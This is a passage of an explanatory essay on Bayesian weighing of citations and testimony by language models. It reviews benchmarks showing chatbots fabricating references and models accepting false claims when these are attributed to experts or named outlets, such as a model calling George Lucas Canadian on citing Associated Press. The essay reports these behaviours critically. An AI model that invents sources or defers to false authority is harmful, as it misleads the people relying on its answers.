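The risk of fabrication barely matters for a reference from a typical published paper, but it matters a great deal for one that a chatbot supplied from memory, though even that citation usually provides some evidence. A model that ignores every reference it cannot confirm treats *f* as 1, which is far too high for most of them.

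### Why a fabricated citation does not refute a claim

If the model learns that the migraine paper doesn't exist, its belief should return to 0.30. This is a large drop if the belief had already risen to 0.72, but the claim is no less likely than it was before the citation. The invented reference was equally likely to appear whether the claim was true or false, so it isn't evidence either way.

The result would be different if invented citations were more common for false claims than for true ones. Suppose campaigners invent a citation for 40% of false claims and 20% of true ones, perhaps because they use real papers when they can find them. The likelihood ratio is then 0.5, and the probability of the claim falls to 0.18. We have less reason to expect this pattern from a chatbot, which can invent a reference for a well-supported claim when its memory of the real papers is poor.

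A thorough search that finds no supporting paper is also evidence against a claim. In the example, a faithful reporter of the literature finds no supporting paper for 40% of true claims and 90% of false ones. The likelihood ratio of 0.4/0.9 lowers the claim's probability from 0.30 to 0.16. So a model that discovers a reference is fabricated and then searches thoroughly for a real one may end up below its prior, but only because the search found nothing.

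By Bayes' rule, the plausibility of a claim also affects how likely its citation is to be real. If fabricated citations support absurd claims as readily as sensible ones, a citation for an absurd claim is more likely to be fabricated. With *q* at 0.9, the chance of fabrication is about 13% when the claim has a prior of 0.30, and it rises to 27% when the prior is 0.01.

But a claim can be improbable without being suspicious. In the 18th century, Richard Price used a lottery to answer David Hume's case against believing reports of miracles, as *Low prior probability and witness reliability* explains. The chance that any given ticket wins is tiny, yet we believe an ordinary newspaper when it prints the winning number. Suppose the newspaper prints a wrong number 1% of the time in a lottery with a million tickets. A mistake could land on any of 999,999 wrong numbers, so the chance of printing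 this particular number in error is about one in 100 million. This offsets the low prior, so the report is 99% likely to be right. Likewise, a study's finding of 20.3% is not suspicious merely because that exact figure was unlikely in advance, since any other exact figure would have been unlikely too. It becomes suspicious if someone inventing a figure would have a special reason to choose that one.

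### Not recognising a reference

The more likely a model would be to recognise a reference if the reference were real, the more suspicious the model should be when it fails to.

Suppose that a model fails to recognise 10% of famous papers, 90% of obscure ones, and 98% of fabricated references, mistaking the other 2% for something it knows. If a cited paper would be famous if it existed, the model is 9.8 times (0.98/0.10) as likely to fail to recognise it when it is fabricated as when it is real. If the paper would be obscure, the ratio is 1.09 (0.98/0.90). Starting from a 5% chance of fabrication, failing to recognise the paper raises the probability to about 34% in the famous case and 5.4% in the obscure one.

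The starting point matters just as much:

| Chance of fabrication beforehand | After not recognising a "famous" paper | After not recognising an obscure paper |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 34% | 5.4% |
| 35% | 84% | 37% |

If a model doesn't recognise a supposedly famous paper in a published bibliography, it should still treat the paper as probably real. Most likely, the model's memory has an ordinary gap or the paper is less famous than it seemed. But if the reference came from a chatbot that often invents references, failing to recognise the paper makes fabrication the likely explanation.

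When a model doesn't recognise a paper, it has to judge whether it should, and the context can help. If a user calls something the founding paper of a large field, the model should expect to have seen it many times in training. A famous author is a poorer guide, because most papers by famous authors are not themselves famous, and fabricated references tend to use the names of prolific researchers. The model recognises almost nothing published after its training cutoff, so failing to recognise a paper supposedly from that period is almost no evidence of whether it is real.

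Recognition is stronger evidence than non-recognition. With the same numbers, recognising an obscure reference lowers the chance that it is fabricated from 5% to about 1%, and recognising a famous one lowers it to about 0.1%. Both results assume that the model recognises only 2% of fabricated references. That rate would be much too low for chimeric references, which can pair a well-known title with invented authors.

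The same reasoning applies when a model is asked whether a reference is valid. *GhostCite* (2026) gave 13 models from 2024 and 2025 a set of 50 valid and 50 invalid references, one at a time, with web search enabled. On average, the models correctly accepted only 30% of the valid references and correctly rejected 46% of the invalid ones. The most accurate, Baidu's ERNIE 4.5, rejected all 50 invalid references but also 44 of the valid ones. A rejection from ERNIE therefore multiplies the odds that a reference is invalid by only 1.14, which would raise a 5% probability to 5.6%. Newer models may well be better judges, but their verdicts should be interpreted the same way. The method also applies to a failed database search, with the database's coverage of real works in place of the recognition rate.

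### Cues that are cheap to fake

A DOI, a journal name or a precise percentage is evidence that a source is real only if real sources have it more often than fabricated ones. Suppose 90% of real references have a DOI and only 9% of invented ones do. A DOI then multiplies the odds that a reference is real by ten. If a new chatbot starts adding a DOI to 90% of the references it invents, a DOI on one of its references no longer changes those odds.

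This happens whenever a cue becomes easy to produce. In *Experts*, a paper on how a layperson can choose between rival experts, Goldman (2001) cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer's point that a confident manner is an especially poor guide where people can make good money from it, as in the courtroom. Kubsch similarly complains that AI prose is fluent and confident whether or not it is correct.

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use to judge experts: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. A bare citation offers mostly credentials, namely the authors' names and the journal, which are also the easiest parts to copy.

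Goldman thinks track records may be the best of the five signs. A layperson today cannot check an astronomer's prediction of a solar eclipse in 2130, but anyone in the right place on the day will be able to. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must know something. For a model with tools, the equivalent is a database or publisher whose records have repeatedly matched the works themselves. Adding a fake paper to a publisher's website is much harder than typing the publisher's name in a citation. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is sceptical of this whole project, but Goldman never claimed that these signs were conclusive.

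Evidence about interests is useful for the same reason. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of the studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A company that publishes an unfavourable result from its own study is acting against its interests. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) argues that such testimony can deserve extra credibility for that reason, although this doesn't settle whether the argument itself is any good. But if the source is unverified, a forger may have invented the company's admission along with everything else, at no harm to the forger's own interests. The model needs to confirm that the study exists before it gives any extra credit for candour.

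### Many reports with one origin

If ten websites repeat a finding from one paper, a model has ten documents but only one piece of evidence. Goldman shows why with Bayes' rule. Suppose that two people, X and Y, both accept a claim. The likelihood ratio for their agreement is the product of two ratios:

(how much likelier X is to accept the claim if it is true than if it is false) × (how much likelier Y is to agree with X if the claim is true than if it is false)

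If Y believes whatever X believes, Y will agree with X whether or not X is right, so the second ratio is 1 and Y's opinion adds nothing. The same is true if Y copies X only 80% of the time, as long as that rate doesn't depend on whether X is right. Goldman's examples are a guru's disciples and people who pass on a rumour. An author who copies a reference from someone else's bibliography without opening the paper is in the same position.

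*When experts disagree* (2006) replies that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. Followers do add evidence when, for example, they have chosen carefully whom to follow. If a cautious reviewer reads many papers and cites only the ones with sound methods, those citations are evidence of the papers' quality. So it matters whether the person citing a paper could have caught a mistake in it.

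Most real cases fall between a pure copy and an independent report. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, give a standard formula for sources whose errors are correlated. If *k* sources have normally distributed errors with the same variance and a correlation of ρ, together they are worth this many independent sources:

*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ]

Sources count in full when the correlation between them, ρ, is 0, and together count as only one when ρ is 1. When ρ is 0.3, three sources count as about 1.9 independent ones, twenty count as about 3.0, and adding more never raises the total above about 3.3.

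Shao and colleagues also worked out exact answers for yes-or-no questions. In their set-up, each report is right 65% of the time, and three reports from one source agree. The table gives the weight of the three reports for each level of dependence. The last column, calculated from those weights, shows what a belief that started at 50% would become.

| Dependence between the reports | Worth this many independent reports | Belief afterwards |
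|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.000 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.702 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.274 | 69% |
| 1 | 1.000 | 65% |

Counting all reports from one source as a single report is exactly right only when they are pure copies. It is a good approximation when they are close to copies, but otherwise it discards evidence. Shao and colleagues found that when the reports were in fact independent, telling two strong models to count each source once made their answers worse, because the models followed the instruction. A model that treats two laboratories' separate experiments as one report gives the evidence too little weight, which is the opposite mistake to counting ten copies of a press release as ten reports.

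It can be hard to tell whether two sources are independent. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) and Niimi's *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* both report near-verbatim recall of highly cited papers. Both also describe 100 computer science references generated by GPT-4.1, so they probably describe the same experiment rather than a replication. A reader who counted them as two separate findings would be overconfident.

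AI systems add their own dependencies. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that three agents that share a model family, a document collection or a tool may provide much less independent information than their three separate messages appear to. The details within one reference are also dependent, because a chatbot that invents a title will usually invent a matching journal, volume and page range. Four consistent details should therefore not count as four confirmations.

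Asking the same source again can still be useful if it has to produce its answer from scratch. Bovens and Hartmann prove that a second matching reading from the same doubtful instrument always adds some confirmation, because an instrument giving random readings would often have given a different one the second time. Similarly, when models generated references repeatedly in *GhostCite*, valid references recurred much more than invented ones. On the paper's measure of stability, valid references scored up to 0.58 and invented ones no more than 0.23.

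### Does a source deserve trust by default?

Philosophers have argued since the 18th century about what a hearer should do when they know nothing about a speaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes two main camps.

*Reductionists*, who trace their view to Hume, hold that we need positive reasons to think a speaker reliable, and that these reasons must ultimately come from something other than testimony, such as our own observations. As Gelfert (2018) notes in *Testimony*, Hume still called reasoning from testimony "even necessary to human life". *Non-reductionists*, who follow Thomas Reid, hold that we may believe what people tell us unless we have a reason not to. Reid thought that humans are naturally disposed to tell the truth and to believe what they hear.

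The philosopher C. A. J. Coady argues against Hume that nobody has personally checked more than a tiny part of what they have been told about history, medicine or biology, and that checking one person's word against another's still relies on testimony. Elizabeth Fricker replies that we don't need to show that testimony in general is reliable. We need only reasons to trust this speaker on this subject, and we often have them. She also worries that a default right to believe what we are told would license gullibility, since it would extend even to an anonymous blogger.

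Coady's objection is even stronger for a language model, because people wrote nearly all of its training data. A model that could accept testimony only on the basis of its own observations could accept very little. But Reid's argument is weak for machine-generated references. It relies on a human tendency to tell the truth, and a program that predicts plausible text can produce a reference to a paper that doesn't exist.

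The two camps disagree about what *f* in the earlier formula should be when the hearer knows nothing about the source. This rarely happens with citations. A model usually knows whether a reference came from a journal article, a user's message or its own memory, and fabrication rates differ enormously among these. Even a non-reductionist would treat a high known rate of fabrication as a reason for doubt, and a reductionist can treat the low rate in published papers as a positive reason for trust, so the two should more or less agree on most actual references.

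Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that humans have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation, and that vigilance is the opposite of blind trust, not of trust in general. They compare it to walking down a crowded street. We trust strangers not to bump into us, but we still casually watch where they are going, and we pay more attention when someone looks distracted or aggressive.

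People apply this vigilance to both the source and what it says. A good source has to be competent, meaning it has genuine information, and benevolent, meaning it intends to share that information. A chatbot that invents a reference to be helpful fails on competence, while a company that sells planted articles fails on benevolence. Sperber and colleagues also stress that judging each source by topic, audience and circumstances takes effort, so people often rely on general impressions. Checking references takes effort for a model too, and it makes sense to spend more of it where *f* is high or a mistake would do harm.

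People's judgements seem to follow the Bayesian pattern at least roughly. In *The Appeal to Expert Opinion*, Harris, Hahn and colleagues (2015) built a Bayesian model of arguments that rely on an expert, with separate terms for expertise and trustworthiness. Its predictions were broadly consistent with participants' ratings of how convincing a claim was in two experiments. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites more recent research in which a Bayesian model best explained how people decide how much of an adviser's advice to take.

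### What if nobody knows the probabilities?

The figures in the migraine example are made up, and a model assessing a real citation will not have exact figures to replace them. The calculation may therefore be only a guess that looks precise.

A model can't avoid making some judgement about *f*, the rate of fabrication. It acts as though *f* were 0 if it accepts every citation as real, and as though *f* were 1 if it ignores every citation it can't confirm. The audits show that both are bad estimates.

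The calculation can also be useful when the inputs are rough. Whatever *f* is, the belief in the migraine claim must lie between 0.30 and 0.72. If the model knows only that the reference came from one of the ten chatbots in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, the belief should be between 0.48 and 0.67. That range is enough for the model to say that the claim is plausible but unsettled, and more precision would not change that answer.

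Rough inputs are also enough to show which unknown matters most. For a reference in a published paper, raising *f* from 0 to 1% lowers the final belief by less than half a percentage point. The strength of the evidence from a genuine paper matters far more. A confirmed paper would raise the belief to only 0.46 if real papers supported 30% of false claims of this kind instead of 10%, and to 0.84 if they supported 5%. In this case a model would do better to estimate how often studies like this one turn out to be wrong than to focus on whether the study exists.

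Researchers can measure some of these quantities. *Towards an empirically informed normative Bayesian scheme* (2022) proposes using empirical studies of what makes experts reliable to inform a Bayesian treatment of expert opinion. Fabrication rates are even easier to measure, but they vary so much that it is hard to choose the right one. In *GhostCite*, between 14% and 95% of generated references were invalid, depending on the model. DeepSeek had the lowest overall rate, but its rate was 2.6% in computer vision and 52.5% in another area of computer science. Rates also varied by date, and across all the models about 28% of generated references dated 2000 were invalid, compared with 99% of those dated 2025. A user who pastes in a list of references may not say which chatbot wrote it, or even that a chatbot did.

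These rates also go out of date as models improve, so a figure from 2025 may be much too pessimistic now. Past averages also don't account for people who change how they deceive once they know what a model checks for.

The right size of the final change in belief is the hardest number to find. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) gave models new information either as something they had learned or as something that "someone said". In 13 of 15 set-ups, the models' probabilities moved 2.0 to 8.9 percentage points less for the hearsay. This is the right direction, but Jhang does not say whether the discount was too large or too small, because the dataset records only which way each piece of information should move a belief. Shao and colleagues could score their models exactly only because they had built an artificial world and set every probability in it.

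## Does attaching a citation change what a model accepts?

By Bayes' rule, an unverified citation should usually make a claim somewhat more believable, or at worst make little difference. Models don't reliably behave this way. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026), the largest test so far, found that adding a citation often led models to make more errors about true claims.

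### True and false claims, real and fabricated citations

The test, AuthorityBench, uses 110,282 claims from four existing datasets. Some are short general-knowledge statements based on Wikipedia, and the rest concern science, medicine and law. About half are true. Most of the false ones pair an exam question with one of its wrong answers. The models saw each claim with a real citation, with a fabricated one, and with none. The two cited versions make up 220,564 prompts.

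A citation here consists of an author's name, a journal or other venue, and a year, inserted using one of 40 templates. Here is a made-up example of a prompt: "According to Lindqvist et al. in the *Journal of Maritime Law* (2009), the answer to 'What is water falling from the sky called?' is 'precipitation'."

Khurana and colleagues ran three small models on the full set and four others on a balanced sample of 15,000 prompts. Another small model, Qwen3-8B, then judged whether each reply was a hallucination, yes or no. The results for fabricated citations were:

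| Model | Errors on true claims with a fabricated citation | Rise compared with no citation (points) | Effect on false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.8% | 22.3 | fewer errors |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 37.3% | 19.6 | fewer errors |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1% | 15.0 | fewer errors |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22.7% | 10.2 | more errors |
| Phi-4 Mini | 40.6% | 3.8 | more errors |
| Gemma 3 4B | 24.1% | 3.7 | more errors |
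| DeepSeek V3.2 | 16.3% | 3.2 | almost none |

Larger models were not consistently more resistant. The paper reports that every model did worst on true claims with fabricated citations, but its figures contradict this for two of them. Gemma 3 4B made errors on 42% of false claims with no citation, and DeepSeek on 19%, both higher than their rates in the table.

Citations had the largest effect on general-knowledge claims, with error rates of 78% for Llama and 77% for Claude when a fabricated citation accompanied a true statement. The effect was smallest for legal claims and often not statistically significant.

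The prestige of the journal hardly mattered. Khurana and colleagues sorted 480 venues into four prestige tiers, and error rates differed by only 0.5 to 3.7 points between tiers, with no steady trend in any model. The region an author's surname came from also made almost no difference. The format of the citation mattered more. Opening with "According to [source]" was one of the two riskiest formats in five of the seven models, while giving only a name and a year was the safest in six.

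### What counted as an error

Khurana and colleagues conclude that citations put models under "authority pressure", which makes them deny facts they would otherwise get right. But this is an odd response to authority, because the claims were true, and a model that deferred to a citation should become more willing to accept the claim.

Part of the explanation may be that many of the real citations were misattributed. In every condition, half of the citations came from a different subject from the claim. The general-knowledge statements had no scholarly references, so their "real" citations came from the science, medical and legal sets. Even within science and medicine, the claims came from exam questions and the citations from separate collections of papers, so nothing ensured that a cited paper supported its claim.

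This would explain why real citations caused nearly as many errors as fabricated ones. They raised GPT 5.4 mini's errors on true claims by 15.6 points, compared with 19.6 for fabricated citations, and DeepSeek's by 2.8 points, compared with 3.2. We can learn little from the experiment about real citations that support the claim, which are the kind a model usually finds in a published paper.

The error rate also depends on how the judge scored mixed replies, because it had to give each reply a single label. The best answer to the rain example is that the claim is right but a maritime law journal is a strange source for it. The judge might have passed this answer, or it might have treated the doubt about the source as a denial of the claim. It could also have flagged a reply that accepted the claim and added that Lindqvist had proved it. The judge received the correct answer and details of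 the source, but the paper includes neither the judge's instructions nor any sample replies, so a reader can't tell which kinds of reply were counted as errors.

Two researchers also labelled 1,500 replies and agreed on 90.7% of them. This is good evidence that people could apply the label consistently, but it doesn't show that the label separated doubt about a source from doubt about a claim.

Claude Haiku 4.5's 77% error rate on general knowledge is suspiciously high. The statements were short, true ones from Wikipedia, and it is hard to believe that the model denied three-quarters of them. The judge probably counted many replies as errors because they questioned the citation or declined to confirm the statement.

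But if every error on a true claim was a rejection and every error on a false claim was an acceptance, adding a fabricated citation reduced Claude's acceptance of true claims from 68% to 53% and of false claims from 17% to about 10%. The citation made Claude more sceptical of true and false claims alike. In signal detection terms, its criterion rose while its sensitivity, measured by *d′*, barely changed, going from about 1.4 to 1.3. Llama and GPT 5.4 mini also made more errors on true claims and fewer on false ones.

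The two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini made more errors on both kinds of claim, which a change of criterion can't explain. Either the citation made them worse at telling true from false, or the judge was also counting other things as errors, such as replies that repeated the invented source as fact.

Some evidence suggests that models detected when a citation didn't fit the claim. On legal claims, DeepSeek's error rate was 7% with a citation from law and 36% with one from another subject, and the other six models also made more errors with the mismatched citations. Claude, however, responded almost identically to matching and mismatched citations in all four subjects, so if it doubted the sources, it doubted them all about equally. Grading the claim and the source separately would largely settle whether models doubted the sources.

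### False claims with famous names

An earlier dataset, FalseCite, does come with sample replies, and they show both models accepting false claims and questionable scoring. In *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies*, Mao, Kaushik and colleagues (2025) built it from about 82,000 false claims. Each citation only names one of 29 organisations or publications, as in "According to *Nature*" or "Experts at the BBC claim that". Some citations were paired with claims at random, and others were matched by topic. GPT-4.1 judged the replies.

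| Model | Hallucination rate, no citation | Random citation | Matched citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 62.5% | 77.9% | 70.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.6% | 53.3% | 45.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.0% | 63.6% | 61.0% |

Some of this effect is clearly deference to a named source. When a prompt told GPT-4o-mini, without citing a source, that a Canadian filmmaker created Darth Vader, the model replied that George Lucas created him and is American. When the prompt credited the claim to Associated Press analysts, the model called Lucas a "Canadian filmmaker" and praised the analysts' research.

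Other replies look better than their scores. One prompt cited World Health Organization data suggesting that water falling from the sky is called "erosion". GPT-4o-mini replied that there seemed to be a misunderstanding of the data and that the correct term was "precipitation" or "rain". Mao and colleagues present this as an example of hallucination because the model fabricated an attribution, though they acknowledge that the correction was valid. Yet they did not count it as a hallucination when Falcon wrote that, according to the World Health Organization, Led Zeppelin was a rock band.

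The scoring may also explain why random citations seemed to do more harm than matched ones. If models were deferring to expertise, matched citations would do more harm, because a music magazine should be more persuasive about a band than the World Health Organization. The judge, GPT-4.1, had no internet access and tended to accept a plausible attribution but mark an absurd one as a hallucination, so a model that repeated both would score worse on the random citations. GPT-4.1 was also only 75.2% accurate on a separate hallucination test.

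FalseCite contains no true claims, so a model that rejected everything would get a perfect score. The dataset therefore could not have revealed the pattern that AuthorityBench found in Claude, Llama and GPT 5.4 mini, where fewer errors on false claims came with more errors on true ones. Citations raised errors on false claims in all three models tested with FalseCite, but in only three of the seven tested with AuthorityBench. The two datasets were tested on different models and use different kinds of citation, and "*Nature* reports" may persuade a model more than an unfamiliar surname with a journal and a year.

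### "An expert says this is true"

An appeal to authority doesn't need a reference. Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested such appeals with false medical information in a *Lancet Digital Health* study, which Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes. They used 20 models and 3.4 million prompts, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center. The false information appeared in hospital discharge notes, short patient cases written for the study and health myths from Reddit. The researchers also reworded the prompts to include common fallacies, such as appeals to popularity or emotion.

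Models accepted 34.6% of the false claims when the prompt added that an expert said they were true, according to Medical Brief, and 32% overall, according to DHInsights. The appeal to authority therefore added about three points at most. Most of the other fallacies in the prompts made models more doubtful, so if the 32% is an average over all the wordings, the rate for neutral wording was higher than 32% and the effect of the expert was even smaller.

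The kind of document had a much larger effect. Models accepted 47% of the false claims in realistic doctor's notes, and Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that social media posts fooled the same models less often. The two kinds of document also made different claims, so the apparent authority of a doctor may not explain the whole difference. The posts contained popular health myths, which a model has probably seen debunked many times in training, while a single recommendation invented for a patient's notes is new to it.

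Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, kept the claim the same and changed only the speaker. They gave 11 open models multiple-choice questions in algebra, law and medicine, followed by one line saying that a certain kind of person thought the answer was, say, B. Each subject had four ranks of speaker, and every speaker endorsed the right answer in one prompt and a wrong one in another. On questions from medical exams, an 8-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1 got 54.3% right with no endorsement. Its accuracy changed as follows:

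| Who endorsed an answer | Change when the endorsed answer was right (points) | Change when it was wrong (points) |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −12.7 | −1.9 |
| Third-year medical student | −4.9 | −3.3 |
| Chief medical resident | +11.6 | −9.3 |
| Board-certified physician | +38.1 | −35.6 |

The physician's endorsement had by far the most influence. When a physician endorsed a wrong answer, the model also became more confident, spreading its probability less evenly over the options.

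Mammen and colleagues call this authority bias, but following an expert who knows more than you is often sensible. In the table, the model got about 92% of questions right when the physician was right and 19% when the physician was wrong. Physicians' endorsements would therefore improve its overall accuracy as long as physicians were right more than about 48% of the time, as most presumably would be on medical exam questions. In the experiment, half of each speaker's endorsements were wrong, but a single prompt contained no evidence of that.

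The model's response to students is harder to defend. It did worse when a first-year student endorsed the right answer than when nobody endorsed any answer. Counting a student's endorsement against an answer makes sense only if students do worse than guessing.

The label "physician" could also be false, like a journal name in a citation, and the experiment doesn't measure whether models allow for that.

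Mammen and colleagues read each answer directly from the probabilities that a model gave to the options. This method may have measured Qwen-2.5-14B's ability at algebra badly, since the model's accuracy was only 29.5% without any hint. That might explain why its accuracy rose by 11 to 19 points when somebody endorsed a wrong answer. The method also gave the four "reasoning" models in the study no chance to write out their thinking before answering, as they normally do. The paper's conclusion that reasoning does not protect a model is therefore mostly untested.

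The same researchers found a way to reduce the effect. They measured the difference between a model's internal activity on correct answers written in the style of a professor and on correct answers written in the style of a school pupil, then subtracted that difference while the model was answering. This reduced the damage from physicians' wrong endorsements, even though the answers used to find the difference contained no job titles. The published comparison covers only wrong endorsements, so it doesn't show whether the change also makes models ignore physicians who are right, which would be another form of blanket scepticism.

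### When the model already knows the answer

A model has more reason to listen to an expert when it is unsure than when it already knows the answer. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, tested four open models with around 30 billion weights, mostly on questions that each model had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. They showed the models either false statements supporting a wrong answer or true but distracting ones, and attributed them to sources of low, medium or high credibility. High-credibility sources included academic papers and well-known news outlets. Accuracy fell, and it fell further with medium- or high-credibility sources than with low-credibility ones.

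A misleading source lowered accuracy more when the model had less related knowledge. Xu and colleagues also asked related questions about each fact. After one misleading source, accuracy fell by 12 to 15 points when the model had answered many of these questions correctly and by 19 to 24 points when it had answered few correctly, although it had seemed equally confident in its original answer. Giving the same answer 30 times is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a model will keep that answer when shown a misleading source.

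Reasoning before answering did not reliably help. Asking Qwen3 to reason step by step increased its loss on the better-supported facts from 14.6 to 33.9 points, while asking it to reconsider after answering reduced the loss to 9.8.

Models may also treat people and machines differently. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) told models that an answer came from human experts, friends or other language models. Models deferred most to the human experts on factual questions, multi-step reasoning and moral judgements. The researchers suggest a plausible explanation, which is that training a model to be cooperative may also teach it to defer.

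*LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found what looks like the opposite. The tested model gave a majority of humans no less weight than an unlabelled majority, but it favoured a majority of AI systems. The two results are compatible if the word "expert" matters more than the word "human".

### "Someone said that"

Even a very vague attribution changes how much a model revises its estimate. Jhang's finding that models discount hearsay, mentioned earlier, came from tests using short everyday scenes. Each scene came with a statement that might be true of it and two new facts, one making the statement more likely and the other less likely. The models estimated the probability that the statement was true before and after reading a new fact, which followed either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that".

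With the first wording, probabilities moved an average of 16 to 29 points in the right direction. The second wording reduced a 25.3-point movement by 5.4 points for GPT-6.1 Sol, and a 22.0-point movement by 3.1 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Only the GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.5-4B set-ups showed no clear reduction. Raising Gemini 3.8 Flash's reasoning effort left its reduction unchanged at 4.1 points.

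A model that rationally discounts hearsay should move less, but in the same direction. In the seven set-ups for which Jhang gives figures, hearsay also made models more likely to move the wrong way. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, this happened with 7.9% of the facts under the first wording and 12.5% under the second. Perhaps "someone said that" sometimes sounded like a hint that the fact was untrue.

The discount also depended on whether the hearsay supported the statement or counted against it. GPT-6.1 Sol discounted hearsay mainly when it counted against the statement, while OLMo-2, a small open model, discounted it almost only when it counted in favour. If a model treated "someone said" as a fixed drop in reliability, we would expect its discounts in the two cases to differ less.

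In Turkish, verb endings can mark hearsay, which takes extra words in English. Jhang cites an experiment by Karakaş and Şimşek that used these endings. The source's credibility had a stable effect on people, but its effect on language models was unstable and often reversed.

### Rank, prestige and the models tested

Telling a model that an expert holds a view usually moves the model towards that view, but attaching a bibliographic reference has no such consistent effect. The effect of a source's rank also varied between experiments. A physician influenced models far more than a student did, but a leading journal influenced them no more than a minor one.

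One possible reason is that "board-certified physician" states the speaker's rank, whereas a journal's name signals rank only if the model has learned the journal's standing, and many of the 480 venues in AuthorityBench are presumably obscure. The difference in tasks may also matter, because a model can simply copy an endorsed answer such as option B, while a citation attached to a statement adds something else to question. Nobody has yet varied job titles and journal names in the same models on the same questions, which would show whether either explanation is right.

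The evidence on expert labels also comes largely from small models. Mammen and colleagues tested no model above 32 billion parameters and warn that larger models may behave differently. Jhang tested the newest models discussed here, but without citations. The commercial models in AuthorityBench, GPT 5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, are both small. Results from older models may not carry over to newer ones, since citations raised GPT-4o-mini's measured errors on false claims by almost 40 points but lowered GPT 5.4 mini's.

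## Can models tell reliable sources from unreliable ones?

Models can tell reliable sources from unreliable ones to some extent, but this barely affects how much they change their answers. *Source discernment* means changing one's belief more for reliable sources than for unreliable ones. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) found almost no source discernment in the 13 models it tested. Its benchmark, Learn2Discern, uses the names of real news outlets instead of job titles or journals.

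### How Learn2Discern works

A model first answers a numeric question, such as what percentage of Americans viewed God as a judge in 1973. The researchers then tell the model that a named outlet gave a different figure, ask "What do you think now?" and measure how much its answer changes.

The researchers generated each outlet's figure themselves by multiplying the true answer by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3, and they varied the outlet independently of the multiplier. A good outlet was therefore wrong as often as a bad one, though a model shown a single question had no evidence of this.

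The 4,248 questions came from two existing question sets, real search queries, a long-running survey of American opinion, and World Bank statistics. The 132 outlets fell into six equal groups, one for each combination of three popularity levels and two reliability levels. The reliability scores combine ratings from several organisations that assess news sites. The researchers ran about 670,000 trials.

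They set out three axioms for how a model should behave. In the formulas below, P₁ is the model's first answer, P₂ is its second, C is the outlet's claim and T is the truth. The size of the change is Δ = |P₁ − P₂|, and ρ is a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when two things are unrelated.

The first axiom is source discernment, that a model should change its answer more for a more reliable source:

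source discernment = ρ(Δ, reliability of the source)

The second is *truth discernment*, that a model should change its answer more when the claim is closer to the truth than its own first answer was:

truth discernment = ρ(Δ, I), where I = |P₁ − T| − |C − T|

If the truth is 60% and the model's first estimate is 40%, a claim of 60% has an *I* of 20 and a claim of 30% has an *I* of −10. The model should change its estimate more in response to the 60% claim.

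The third is *correct defence*, that a model should keep a correct answer when a source contradicts it:

correct defence = 1 − P(P₂ ≠ P₁, given that P₁ = T and C ≠ T)

In a survey of 299 American chatbot users, large majorities agreed with all three axioms. But the third is a poor rule of reasoning, because a model can't be certain its answer is correct. A model that is 60% sure of a figure should often give it up when a good source contradicts it, even if the figure later turns out to be right. The third axiom also limits what the first can measure, because a model that always kept its correct answers would treat every outlet alike in the 36.5% of trials where its first answer was correct.

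### Better at judging claims, no better at judging sources

These are the scores for six of the 13 models:

| Model | Source discernment | Truth discernment | Correct defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.03 | −0.04 | 58% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.03 | −0.25 | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.02 | −0.01 | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.08 | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.04 | 0.09 | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 92% |

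Across all models, the change in an answer correlated at about 0.03 with the outlet's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that models have learned to use popularity as a proxy for trustworthiness. Both correlations are so small, though, that the outlet's name hardly mattered.

The correlation is a crude measure because it pools questions whose answers are on very different scales. A change of 1,000 is huge for a percentage but tiny for a country's population. The researchers also compared pairs of trials with the same question and multiplier. The more reliable outlet produced the larger change in only 51% to 52% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

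This score may slightly understate the models' ability because a tie counts as half a win. Models kept their first answer in 48% of all trials, so ties must have been common. If half the pairs were ties and the more reliable outlet won 54% of the rest, the score would be 52%, but even 54% would show very weak discernment.

Newer and larger models were generally better at judging claims. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, truth discernment rose from 0.08 to 0.22, while source discernment fell from 0.06 to 0.03. The researchers suggest this may be because a model can judge a claim by general reasoning but needs specific knowledge of an outlet to judge its reliability.

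Models also made the best use of outside information on subjects where their own knowledge was strongest. They were worst at distinguishing helpful figures from harmful ones where their knowledge had gaps, which retrieval is supposed to fill.

Learn2Discern tested no model newer than GPT-5, from August 2025, so its results don't show how the best models of late 2026 would score. Still, the lack of improvement up to GPT-5 is a reason not to assume the problem has gone away.

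### Misjudging a source and ignoring one's own judgement

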